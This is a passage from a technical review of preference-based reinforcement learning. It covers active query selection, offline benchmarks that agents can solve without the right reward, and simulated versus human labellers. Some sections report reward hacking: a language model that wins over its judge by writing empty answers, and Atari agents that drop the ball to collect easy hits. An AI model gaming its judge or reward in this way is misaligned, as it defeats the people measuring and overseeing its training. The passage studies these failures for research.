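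Their rule scores each pair by the half-width of its confidence interval minus the size of the estimated difference. The scores here are 2 − 3 = −1 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the rule selects the close pair. A tie does not always score high. Pair X in the earlier example would score zero because all three models predict a tie.

The potential saving is large. Zhao and Jun analyse a case with d unrelated comparisons, where one pair is nearly tied, with a reward difference of ε, and the others differ by 1. A rule based only on uncertainty spreads its questions evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² labels to get every comparison right. Zhao and Jun's rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, before constants and logarithmic factors. This example suits their rule very well because a label for one pair gives no information about the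 others, whereas in real data one label usually helps with many pairs.

The test used human judgements of chatbot answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. A fixed language model turned each answer into a list of numbers, and only a linear reward function that took those numbers as input was trained on the labels. Over 50 runs, training on labels chosen by the rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than training on labels chosen at random or by four other active rules. The ranking of the other rules depended on the label budget. One standard design did well early and then stopped improving, while a rule that always chose the closest pair started slowly and caught up.

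Zhao and Jun also used the reward functions to pick the best of eight chatbot answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. The new rule averaged higher than each of the five alternatives at all three budgets, but some of the confidence intervals included zero.

Fifty runs make these averages precise, but every run uses a different random split of the same dataset, so the results show little about other datasets. The linear reward function also removes most of the randomness of neural network training, and no language model was trained on the rewards.

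### Random selection in DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a language model does learn from the chosen questions. The researchers used online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new answers during training and learns from comparisons between them. They trained four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to be harmless, helpful or good at following instructions. The judges were other AI models, mostly reward models, and ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5. The researchers ran each setting with three random seeds.

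The active method first picks the prompts whose answers are most unpredictable, then picks from those the pairs of answers with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward. The model already strongly favors one answer in these pairs, so the DPO loss produces a large correction if the judge disagrees and changes the model very little if the judge agrees. This is nearly the reverse of Zhao and Jun's rule, which selects pairs where neither answer is clearly preferred.

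Oh and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the same model before DPO. The table shows these win rates for the six settings in which GPT-5 or one of its smaller versions was the judge.

| Goal | Model | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
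| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Following instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Following instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Following instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

Random selection did better in all six. In two of them, the model trained with active selection did no better than it had before DPO. Across all 27 settings, random selection had the higher win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection offers little or no benefit, which understates how poorly it did. Under Welch's t-test, random selection's lead is significant in at least five settings, and active selection's in none.

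A high win rate can be misleading, because a model can learn to exploit its judge. In one case, Gemma-2B ended up writing only empty answers while its win rate rose above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore also tested general ability on seven standard benchmarks. Active selection scored 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points higher on this measure in the three harmlessness settings in the table.

The clearest reported benefit of active selection is preventing collapse. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with a safety-focused judge, its benchmark accuracy changed by −9.55 ± 15.90 points with random selection and by +0.06 ± 0.36 with active selection. The large standard deviation for random selection suggests that one of the three runs lost nearly 30 points and the other two changed little.

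The full results make this benefit less certain. Average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six settings with random selection, including two with Llama-3.2-3B, and in three with active selection. Two of those three settings also had drops this large with random selection. If each drop reflects a single failed run, random selection failed in 6 of 81 runs and active selection in 3 of 81. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about half the time.

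Active selection was also slow, and the extra time brought no improvement. One cycle of generating answers, choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. Three extra minutes of computing could have been worthwhile if they had saved human labels, since a person who takes five seconds per comparison needs more than five minutes to label 64 pairs. Active selection doesn't always add this much time. PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes with active questions and 10 with random ones.

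Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, so their results don't rule out gains from others.

### Why the results differ

Selection can help only if some candidates are much more useful than others. Zhou and Biyik's software chose from 150,000 pairs of recorded clips, many of which would probably have improved the reward model little. In online DPO, every candidate is a fresh answer from the current model, so even a random pair is relevant to the model's current behavior. Oh and colleagues offer this as one reason random selection did so well. This explanation fits Hu and colleagues' finding that recent clips make good questions even without a scoring rule.

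Noise in the labels also matters, especially for rules that favour close pairs. If two clips are almost equally good, a perfect simulated teacher still picks the better one every time, so its label gives one bit of information about which is better. A person who gets such pairs right 60% of the time gives only 1 − H(0.6), or 0.03 bits. Experiments with perfect teachers can therefore exaggerate the value of asking about close pairs. But Zhao and Jun found gains with human labels, so noise doesn't always cancel the benefit.

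Choosing questions may also help more when the model has more left to learn. Oh and colleagues suggest that pretrained language models need so little further training that almost any reasonable set of comparisons will do. They didn't test this directly, since their weaker and stronger models also differ in other ways. Zhou and Biyik's results partly fit this idea. Active questions helped the ensemble much more than the stronger PreferenceEKF, but they didn't help dropout, which performed worst of all, perhaps because a weak model is also bad at identifying useful questions.

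The results also depend on what researchers measure. Zhou and Biyik's gains, and most of Zhao and Jun's, are in how well a reward model predicts preferences. Zhou and Biyik's gains disappeared when they trained agents on the rewards, and Oh and colleagues found no reliable gain in the trained language models. The best evidence that active selection improves a trained agent is still the experiment in *B-Pref*, which used a single walking task and simulated teachers.

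## Offline benchmarks that can be solved without the right reward

A more drastic null baseline than random questions is to discard everything the teacher contributed and train the agent on a reward of zero at every step. On some widely used offline PbRL datasets, this agent does about as well as one trained on the true reward, even though it ought to fail.

In offline PbRL, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, often around a million steps in total, without acting during training. This avoids trial and error, which could be dangerous on a real robot. A reward model trained on a few hundred labelled pairs of clips assigns a reward to every recorded step, and an offline RL algorithm trains a policy on those rewards.

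*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) notes that most papers on offline preference-based RL test their methods on D4RL, a standard set of offline RL datasets. Its best-known tasks use three simulated bodies: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The dataset names describe the agent that produced the data. "Random" data come from an untrained agent, "medium" data from a half-trained agent and "expert" data from a fully trained one. "Medium-replay" contains everything the half-trained agent did while it was learning, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data.

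### Training on a constant reward

Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, replaced every reward in D4RL datasets with zero, or with the dataset's average reward. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, give the full results for an algorithm called advantage-weighted regression (AWR), averaged over three seeds. Let T, A and Z be the scores after training on the true, average and zero rewards, and R the score of an agent that acts at random. They define

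$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max\big(T-\max(A,Z,R),\,0\big)}{T-\min(A,Z,R)}\times 100\%$$

A degradation of 0% means that at least one of the three uninformed agents matched the agent trained on the true reward.

| Dataset | True | Average | Zero | Random agent | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 | 0% |
| Hopper-random | 123 | 130 | 29 | 18 | 0% |
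| HalfCheetah-medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah-medium-replay | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 | −286 | 4.6% |
| HalfCheetah-random | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 | 20% |
| Flow-merge-random | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 | 58% |
| Maze2D-medium | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 | 86% |
| Maze2D-umaze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 | 87% |

The true reward matters most in the two mazes, where a ball has to reach a target. The recordings show the ball travelling to many different places, so only the reward identifies the right destination. In Flow-merge, a simulation of traffic joining a motorway, the recordings come from random behaviour and contain little worth copying.

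Shin and colleagues kept five datasets for testing reward learning: the two mazes, Flow-merge-random, HalfCheetah-random and Kitchen-complete, in which a robot arm handles objects in a kitchen. Their threshold was 20% degradation, down from 25% in the 2021 version, and HalfCheetah-random only just reaches it. The Kitchen figures are less reliable. The paper reports 16.7% degradation for Kitchen-mixed, but the scores it prints, 0.3 with the true reward and 0.5 with the average one, should give 0%.

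AWR's design explains much of this. It trains the policy to copy recorded actions, giving each action the weight

$$e^{(G-V)/\beta}$$

where G is the total reward that followed the action, V is the average total expected from that situation, and β controls how strongly the weights differ. If every reward is zero, G and V are zero too, so every action has a weight of 1. AWR then becomes behaviour cloning, which simply imitates the recordings.

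A positive constant reward can work better than a zero reward because it gives longer recordings higher total rewards. Hopper's episodes end when it falls, so a recording's length indicates how well the agent was hopping. This probably explains why the average reward worked as well as the true reward on Hopper-random, while a zero reward did much worse.

The expert datasets are weaker evidence than their low degradation suggests. On HalfCheetah-expert, AWR with the true reward scored only 468, about a ninth of its score on HalfCheetah-medium. The trivial rewards matched the true one on HalfCheetah-expert because AWR learned little from the expert recordings with any of these rewards.

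### Why a wrong reward can still work

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger test with five stronger algorithms and ten seeds. They tried zero rewards, random rewards and the true reward with its sign reversed. The table shows D4RL scores for two of the algorithms, on a scale where 0 is a random agent and 100 is an expert. ATAC is explicitly pessimistic about behaviour missing from the data, and IQL is the algorithm that many PbRL papers use.

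| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | ATAC: true | ATAC: zero | ATAC: negated | IQL: true | IQL: zero | IQL: negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-random | 4 | 6 | 23 | 31 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Hopper-medium | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 57 | 53 | 63 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 27 | 102 | 66 | 48 | 61 | 17 | 4 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 42 | 51 | 43 | 41 | 50 | 39 | 35 |
| Walker2d-expert | 108 | 110 | 108 | 108 | 111 | 108 | 108 |

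On Hopper-medium, ATAC did better with a negated reward than with the true one, and far better than behaviour cloning, so imitation alone can't explain its performance.

Li and colleagues explain this by a "survival instinct". An offline agent can't test actions that are missing from the data, so it can't correct an overly optimistic guess about them. Offline algorithms therefore assume that unfamiliar situations are bad, and the agent learns to avoid anything that might lead to one, even many steps later. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises whatever reward it receives, subject to staying within the recorded behaviour. If nearly all behaviour that meets this constraint also does the task well, the choice of reward has little effect on the agent's performance.

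Suppose a robot can either step forward or lunge, which makes it fall over. The true reward is 1 per action, and each step of delay multiplies future reward by 0.9, so stepping forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The recordings stop whenever the robot falls, so the algorithm assigns a very low value, say −20, to the state after a fall. The estimated value of lunging is therefore the immediate reward plus 0.9 × (−20) = −18.

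| Reward in the data | Value of always stepping | Value of lunging |
|---|---|---|
| True (1 per action) | 10 | −17 |
| Zero | 0 | −18 |
| Negated (−1 per action) | −10 | −19 |

The agent chooses to step under all three rewards. Behaviour cloning does worse. If 10% of the recorded actions are lunges, the clone also lunges 10% of the time and falls within ten actions in about 65% of attempts.

If the dataset also includes recordings of the robot standing still, which earns a true reward of 0, standing and stepping are worth the same under the zero reward. Under the negated reward, standing is worth 0 and stepping −10, so the robot stands still. Varied recordings offer several ways to survive, and the agent needs a good reward to choose between them. This happened on Hopper-medium-replay. HalfCheetah has a different limitation because its episodes all have the same length. Avoiding an early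 end therefore brings no benefit, and agents with wrong rewards did little better than behaviour cloning.

The effect also depends on the algorithm and on how researchers prepare the data. Another algorithm, CQL, scored 81 on Walker2d-medium with the true reward but only 2 with a reward of zero. Li and colleagues also removed the recorded moment of falling from the Hopper and Walker2d data when they changed the reward. Had they left it in, the data would have shown that a fall ends the episode and stops all further reward. In the toy example, lunging under the negated reward would then be worth −1, so the robot would lunge and fall over.

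The true reward also had some influence on the agents trained with wrong rewards, because Li and colleagues used it to choose settings. For most algorithms, they tried up to four combinations of settings, mainly controlling pessimism, for each dataset and type of reward. They kept the combination with the best true score, then ran ten new seeds for the final results.

### Preference methods tested on D4RL

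If an agent can do well with a meaningless reward, a good score doesn't show that a method learned the teacher's preferences. The evidence for three well-known offline PbRL methods came from D4RL.

- Preference Transformer (PT) uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, as its reward model, so the reward for a step can depend on earlier steps. It then trains the policy with IQL.
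- Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) has no separate reward model and fits the agent's Q-function to the preferences.
- Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization (DPPO), which is different from DPO, trains a network to predict preferences and then trains the policy to act more like the preferred clips than the rejected ones.

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared DPPO with PT using human labels. The table shows its results beside those of the agents that Li and colleagues trained without any useful reward.

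| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | ATAC, zero reward | PT | DPPO | IQL, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-medium-replay | 36 | 34 | 42 | 41 | 44 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 27 | 66 | 60 | 73 | 101 |
| Walker2d-medium-replay | 19 | 67 | 43 | 51 | 75 |
| Hopper-medium-expert | 54 | 106 | 68 | 107 | 84 |
| Walker2d-medium-expert | 103 | 97 | 110 | 109 | 108 |

On Walker2d-medium-expert, behaviour cloning scores within 7 points of every preference method, so the preference labels added little. On Walker2d-medium-replay, the zero-reward agent beats both preference methods. But comparisons between papers are rough. With the true reward, IQL scored 101 on Hopper-medium-replay in An and colleagues' runs and 61 in Li and colleagues' runs. ATAC may also simply be a stronger algorithm on some of these datasets.

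An and colleagues avoided some of the worst cases. They chose the locomotion datasets with the most varied behaviour and left out Kitchen-complete because its recordings are all successful and almost equally good. On the replay datasets for Hopper and Walker2d, DPPO beats behaviour cloning by more than 30 points, so it probably learned something useful from the labels there.

DPPO's training objective also contains a form of imitation. Let d be the average distance between the policy's actions and the recorded actions in a clip, with w for the preferred clip and l for the rejected one. DPPO minimises

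$$\log\left(1+e^{\,d_w-\lambda d_l}\right)$$

where λ is less than 1. Suppose a coin toss decides every label, so each clip is preferred half the time. The objective then pulls the policy towards a clip with strength 1 and pushes it away with strength λ, which leaves a net pull towards the recordings. Even with meaningless labels, DPPO partly copies the data.

Rajaram and colleagues' tests with wrong labels provide evidence that offline benchmarks can be solved without the right reward. On Walker2d-medium-expert, DPPO scored 108.7 with the original human labels and 108.6 after they flipped 40% of the labels. PT's results on the same dataset are more informative because PT has a reward model, which they could compare with the true reward.

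| Labels flipped | Correlation of PT's reward with the true reward | PT's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 109.7 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 109.9 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 109.4 |
| 40% | −0.14 | 93.7 |

The learned reward lost most of its connection to the true one before the score moved at all.

Datasets like this can also produce false rankings. Shin and colleagues tested several ways of choosing questions on Hopper-expert, where a constant reward had matched the true one. On a scale where 100 is the agent trained on the true reward, random questions scored 69 and questions chosen by information gain scored 122. The difference is more likely noise than a benefit of active selection, because each average covers only three seeds and using the interquartile mean instead shrinks the gap from 53 points to 16.

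D4RL is still in use. Rajaram and colleagues, for example, tested SARA only on D4RL, which they list as a limitation. Their main comparison includes an agent trained on the true reward but none trained on a constant reward. A constant-reward agent needs no preference labels, so including one would show how much of each score depends on them.

### Harder datasets

Choi and colleagues built new datasets with this problem in mind. Most of their tests use Meta-world tasks with recordings from the whole course of an agent's training, so the data include both good and bad behaviour. But a Meta-world task can still be solvable without the right reward. Li and colleagues found that CQL, using recordings that marked success as the end of the episode, opened a window in 83% of attempts with the true reward and 82% with a reward of zero. On a door-opening task, replacing the true reward with zero cut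 its success rate from 82% to 7%.

The table shows average success rates over Choi and colleagues' eight main tasks, with six seeds per task. They scored the last five policies of each run instead of picking the best checkpoint. OPRL, Shin and colleagues' method, chooses questions by disagreement. SeqRank compares each new clip with the previous one to build short rankings.

| Method | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
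|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 40% | 44% |
| PT | 41% | 39% |
| OPRL | 43% | 43% |
| IPL | 24% | 30% |
| DPPO | 15% | 16% |
| SeqRank | 50% | 54% |
| LiRE | 75% | 83% |
| IQL with the true reward | 86% | 86% |

PT and DPPO had performed almost as well as agents trained on the true reward on some D4RL datasets. Here PT did no better than an ordinary reward model, and DPPO did much worse. Choi and colleagues ran all the rival methods themselves, so poor tuning may explain some of these weaker results. DPPO got the best result on one task, closing a box, when the recordings came from a noisy expert, which fits its tendency to imitate.

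The new method, Listwise Reward Estimation (LiRE), arranges clips in ranked lists. To place a new clip, the teacher compares it with the middle clip in the list, then with the middle clip of the half where it belongs, and so on. Ranking eight clips this way takes at most 17 comparisons and yields 28 ordered pairs for training. In the experiments, each label produced about 11 pairs. The method assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. It also makes labelling harder to share between people, since each question depends on the previous answer.

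LiRE makes a second change, which has nothing to do with lists. It replaces the exponentials in the Bradley-Terry formula with the rewards themselves:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{R(A)}{R(A)+R(B)}$$

The new formula requires positive rewards. If three clips have totals of 1, 2 and 3 under the usual formula, totals of 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 give the same predictions under the new one. The gap between the best two clips becomes much larger than the gap between the worst two, which may help the agent tell good behaviour from excellent behaviour.

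Choi and colleagues gave the ordinary reward model this new formula on four tasks, with 500 labels.

| Task | Ordinary model | With new formula | LiRE | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press Topdown | 10% | 37% | 67% | 47% |
| Box Close | 10% | 11% | 52% | 2% |
| Dial Turn | 50% | 77% | 79% | 94% |
| Lever Pull | 51% | 70% | 96% | 44% |

On average, one change to the formula closes about 43% of the gap without any ranked lists. The main comparison exaggerates the value of the lists because the rival methods kept the usual formula. The lists still help, since SeqRank with the new formula averaged 62% over the eight tasks, against LiRE's 75%. In a small test with 200 real labels per method, all from one of the authors, the new formula raised the ordinary model from 38% to 43%, while the ranked lists alone raised it to 78%.

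Choi and colleagues also varied the number of labels from 50 to 2,000 on three tasks. The ordinary reward model never passed 50% success on any of them. The new formula improved its results considerably, though they remained poor on Box Close with 500 labels and on a button-pressing task with a wall in the way. On the wall task, LiRE with 100 labels beat both versions with 2,000. It also beat the agent trained on the true, hand-written reward, which succeeded in 56% of attempts, so that agent's performance isn't an upper limit there.

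### When robustness to a bad reward is useful

Someone who wants a robot to walk may not care whether it learned from the labels or the recordings. Li and colleagues present the survival instinct as an advantage and call offline RL "doubly robust", because it can succeed if either the reward is right or the recordings favour good behaviour. In fields where rewards are hard to write, collecting careful recordings might be easier than collecting thousands of labels.

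They tested a version of this idea on 16 simulated safety tasks by deleting every recorded step that broke a safety rule and training ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on nine tasks, while the best specialised safety algorithm for each task did so on seven. But the approach failed when the agent had to move in a circle, where ATAC exceeded the limit by a factor of about three to six.

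This robustness supports a claim about offline RL and good recordings, but not the claim that a preference method needs few labels, because zero labels might have done just as well. It can also work against the user. Li and colleagues warn that if the recordings favour behaviour the user doesn't want, even the correct reward may not prevent it.

Preferences matter most when the user wants something that the recordings don't already favour. Shin and colleagues tested this with 1,000 recordings of a randomly moving cart with a pole attached. Each recording lasted 200 steps, and on average the pole spun clockwise with the cart in view for about 71 of them and anticlockwise for about 72. After training on preferences for clockwise spinning, OPRL's agent spun the pole clockwise for 128 steps. With the opposite preferences and the same recordings, it spun the pole anticlockwise for 190. A constant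 reward can't produce both results, because it would be the same in both cases.

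## Simulated teachers compared with human labellers

Most of the label counts in PbRL papers come from a program that reads the ground-truth reward and never makes a mistake. Human labellers make mistakes, disagree with each other, and sometimes want something that the reward doesn't measure. A method that needs 500 simulated labels might therefore need 1,000 human ones. If human labels affected every method equally, users could still trust the published rankings, but the rankings could be wrong if some methods are affected more than others.

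### Teachers with built-in faults

Lee and colleagues gave B-Pref five imperfect teachers, so that researchers could study human-like errors without hiring people. The teachers start from a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that uses the true reward:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}}, \qquad R(A)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{\,H-t}\, r_t$$

Here r_t is the true reward at step t of a clip with H steps. With a very large β, the teacher always picks the better clip, and with a β of 0 it picks at random. A γ below 1 gives more weight to the end of the clip. A separate setting, ε, is the chance that the teacher reverses its answer. Each imperfect teacher differs from the perfect one in only one way.

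| Teacher | Setting | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Random | β = 1 | chooses with the probability in the formula |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skipping | threshold of 10% | declines to answer if both clips earn very little |
| Indifferent | threshold of 10% | calls two clips equal if their rewards are close |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | judges mostly by the end of the clip |

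The thresholds rise as the agent improves. Suppose the agent averages 500 points in an episode of 1,000 steps, so a typical 50-step clip earns 25. The threshold is a tenth of that, or 2.5. The skipping teacher skips the query if neither clip earns 2.5 points, and the indifferent teacher labels the clips equal if their totals differ by less than 2.5.

The random teacher is wrong mostly on close pairs. It is right 73% of the time when the clips differ by one point and 99% of the time when they differ by five. The mistaken teacher is as likely to be wrong when one walker strides along and the other lies on the floor as it is on a close pair. The short-sighted teacher gives about 65% of the weight to the last ten steps of a 50-step clip.

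Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE and Preference PPO often did badly with the random and mistaken teachers. On Quadruped-walk, though, the skipping and indifferent teachers led to better walking than the perfect one. Cheng and colleagues later published figures for PEBBLE with most of these teachers. The table shows means and standard deviations. Where the paper gives the number of runs, it is five.

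| Teacher | Walker-walk | Quadruped-walk | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 877 ± 44 | 620 ± 194 | 100% | 37 ± 45% |
| Indifferent | 931 ± 18 | 743 ± 107 | 100% | 53 ± 34% |
| Skipping | 904 ± 27 | 776 ± 66 | 100% | 55 ± 34% |
| Short-sighted | 763 ± 166 | 623 ± 200 | 99.8% | 48 ± 40% |
| Mistaken, 10% | 749 ± 123 | – | 93 ± 11% | – |
| Mistaken, 30% | 431 ± 157 | 125 ± 38 | 22 ± 14% | 9 ± 5% |

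Most of the differences in the first five rows could be noise. Even the drop from 877 to 749 on Walker-walk with 10% mistakes is only about 2.2 standard errors, slightly too small to be significant with so few runs. Performance clearly falls with 30% mistakes, even though those agents had two to four times as many labels as the agents at 10%.

The indifferent teacher beat the perfect one on three tasks and tied on the fourth. No single gap is convincing, but the direction matches Lee and colleagues' result on Quadruped-walk. A teacher that can report no preference may therefore be more useful than one that always picks a preferred option.

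### What wrong labels cost

Information theory gives a rough estimate of how many more labels are needed when a teacher makes mistakes. If a teacher reverses each answer with probability ε, independently of the clips, a label carries at most 1 − H(ε) bits, where H is the entropy function used earlier for choosing questions. The limit is 0.53 bits at a 10% error rate, 0.28 at 20% and 0.12 at 30%. Matching the information in 1,000 perfect labels would take at least 1,900, 3,600 and 8,400 labels respectively.

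Cheng and colleagues' results for their own method, RIME, fit this pattern. On Walker-walk with 500 labels, RIME scored 909 at a 10% error rate, 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. Doubling the labels at 30% raised the score to 741, well short of 909. By the calculation above, matching the score at 10% would take about 2,200 labels.

RIME limits the damage from wrong labels by checking each label against the reward model's own prediction. It ignores labels that differ too much from that prediction, and it reverses a label if the model gave it a probability below 1 in 1,000. Averaged over five error rates, RIME scored 838 on Walker-walk against PEBBLE's 692, and it pressed the button in 86% of attempts against 50%. On Cheetah-run, it brought no improvement.

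Lee and colleagues tried a simpler remedy. They replaced the labels 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05, so that no single answer could influence the reward model too strongly, and found only marginal gains. When Cheng and colleagues tried a similar correction at a 30% error rate, PEBBLE scored 425 on Walker-walk with it and 431 without it.

All of these tests spread the mistakes evenly over easy and hard pairs, but people's mistakes probably aren't spread that way. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to teach the one-legged Hopper to do backflips. The students were told only the goal and gave 100 labels per run. Their answers disagreed with an expert's hand-written backflip reward nearly 40% of the time, yet RIME learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

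If 40% of the answers had been wrong at random, 100 labels would have carried about three bits, enough to choose between eight equally likely possibilities but far too little to pick out a backflip. Many of the students' disagreements with the reward must have been less harmful than random errors. Some were probably on pairs where neither clip was much better. On others, the students may have had a different idea of a good backflip from the expert who wrote the reward. An error rate measured in people therefore can't simply be used as ε in a simulation.

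### A crowd teaches a walker

The most thorough comparison of human and simulated labels is *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), by some of the researchers behind REED. They taught the two-legged walker to stand, walk and run, using a version of PEBBLE with REED's prediction task, and trained each agent for 500,000 steps. The reward model received 1,000 labels in ten rounds of 100, spaced 20,000 steps apart.

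The crowd saw 200 pairs per round, and 50 people judged each pair. They could prefer either clip, call the two equal or say that they couldn't tell. The majority answer became the label, and the researchers discarded pairs for which the majority couldn't tell. Altogether, 2,033 people in 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers.

The scores below are normalised returns over ten seeds. The first two columns cover a short training run after one round of questions, when the crowd and the simulated teacher had judged the same clips. The other columns cover full training, before and after the last round.

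| Task | Crowd, one round | Simulated, one round | Crowd, before last round | Simulated, before last round | Crowd, after last round | Simulated, after last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

After the first round, the crowd's labels worked better than the simulated teacher's. Metcalf and colleagues suggest this is because people often called two clips equal, while the simulated teacher never did. At that stage the walker is mostly flailing, so ranking one clip above another teaches the reward model little. This explanation fits the good results of B-Pref's indifferent teacher.

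The early advantage was small in practice. After 30,000 steps, an agent trained on the true reward still runs badly, so the crowd's 1.01 means only that the agent trained on the crowd's labels ran equally badly. Averaged over the period before the last round, the crowd and the simulated teacher were within 0.02 of each other on every task.

After the last round, the simulated teacher's agents pulled ahead of the human labellers' agents, with the largest gap, 0.35, at standing. That gap is more than ten times the 0.03 spread the paper reports for each score. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people give worse guidance once the agent's behaviour is close to the goal.

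Careless answers are unlikely to be the cause. If 50 people are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. People also agreed more as training went on, even though their labels were producing a worse score. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last.

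One possible reason is that people agreed on a standard that differs from the hand-written reward. A person may see two clips of an upright walker as equally good, while the reward scores them differently because of small differences in posture. The agent that the crowd trained to walk was running, with both feet off the ground at once, and it still scored 0.80. Because the hand-written reward determines the score, an agent loses points wherever people's standards differ from it, even if people would be happy with the result.

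Agreement between labellers was also a poor guide to which labels to keep. Metcalf and colleagues took the first round's pairs and trained on the 100 with the most agreement, the 100 with the least, or 100 chosen at random. On the walking task, the scores were 0.56 for most agreement, 0.49 for least and 0.87 for random. Pairs on which everyone agrees may be too obvious to be very informative. Companies that pay several people to label each pair and keep only the unanimous answers could be discarding useful labels.

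Nor did the crowd need to match the simulated teacher for the agents to perform alike. After the first round, their labels matched on 75% of pairs for walking, 71% for standing and 58% for running, but running had the smallest gap in score. (That may only be because neither agent had learned to run yet.)

Metcalf and colleagues say their results "justify the use of synthetic labellers to develop and ablate PbRL methods", where ablating means removing parts of a method to see which ones matter. They are more cautious in their conclusion, where they warn that findings about an algorithm's performance may not hold when people provide the labels. This caution is warranted because they tested only one method. If human labels lowered every method's score by the same amount, the rankings would stay the same, but testing one method can't show whether that happens.

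The ten seeds are also weaker evidence than ten separate crowds would be. After each round, the researchers made ten datasets, each a random draw of 100 pairs from the same 200 labelled pairs. The spread between seeds shows how much the choice of pairs matters, but not how much the results would change with new clips and new people. Few users could collect 50 opinions per label. A single person's labels would contain many more random mistakes, so the gap at the end of training could be larger.

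### When people teach a different goal

In the original 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, human labels were 50% to 100% as efficient as simulated ones on most of the simulated robots. On seven Atari games, 5,500 human labels per game often gave results similar to those from 3,300 simulated labels, so in those cases a human label was about 60% as efficient as a simulated one.

Human labellers did better than the simulated teacher on two tasks because they rewarded useful intermediate steps. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the instructions were to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. In the driving game Enduro, an agent acting at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so the game's score gives it little to learn from, but the labellers favoured any progress towards overtaking. In Q*bert, however, the agent taught by people never got past the first level, perhaps because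 clips of one or two seconds were hard to judge. Each human result comes from a single run, so any of these differences could be luck.

Human labellers' tendency to reward progress can also make results worse. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on nine games, using preferences and recordings of an expert player. Human labels were better than simulated ones in one game, similar in most, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

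In Breakout and Pong, the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The agents sometimes learned to let the ball drop, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game full of traps, the labellers punished every death, although dying does not lower the game's score, and the agent became passive.

Ibarz and colleagues also estimated that their labellers made mistakes on 5–10% of pairs, and they tested the effect of such mistakes by running simulated teachers with various error rates. Mistakes at that level made little difference in most games but substantially reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Random errors therefore explain part of the failure in that game, while the failures in Breakout and Pong come mainly from what the labellers chose to reward.

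This distinction matters for claims about how many labels are needed. More labels average out random mistakes, so training a good agent with a noisy teacher just takes more of them. But if people consistently reward hitting the ball, more labels only teach the agent to do that more precisely. None of B-Pref's five teachers reproduces this problem, because all of them judge by the benchmark's own reward, even if they make mistakes in applying it.

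People also answer late and at irregular times. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, the simulated teacher answered after every 100,000 steps of training, while the human labellers answered about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps. Some of their answers therefore concerned behaviour the agent had already abandoned. Christiano and colleagues suspect that their contractors' uneven pace also did harm, by concentrating labels on a few stages of training. They also mention inconsistency between contractors who labelled the same run. B-Pref's simulated teachers answer immediately and judge by the same reward throughout training.

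### Do the rankings carry over?

Testing whether a ranking carries over takes at least two methods, A and B, each trained with both kinds of labeller. The quantity to measure is the change in A's lead:

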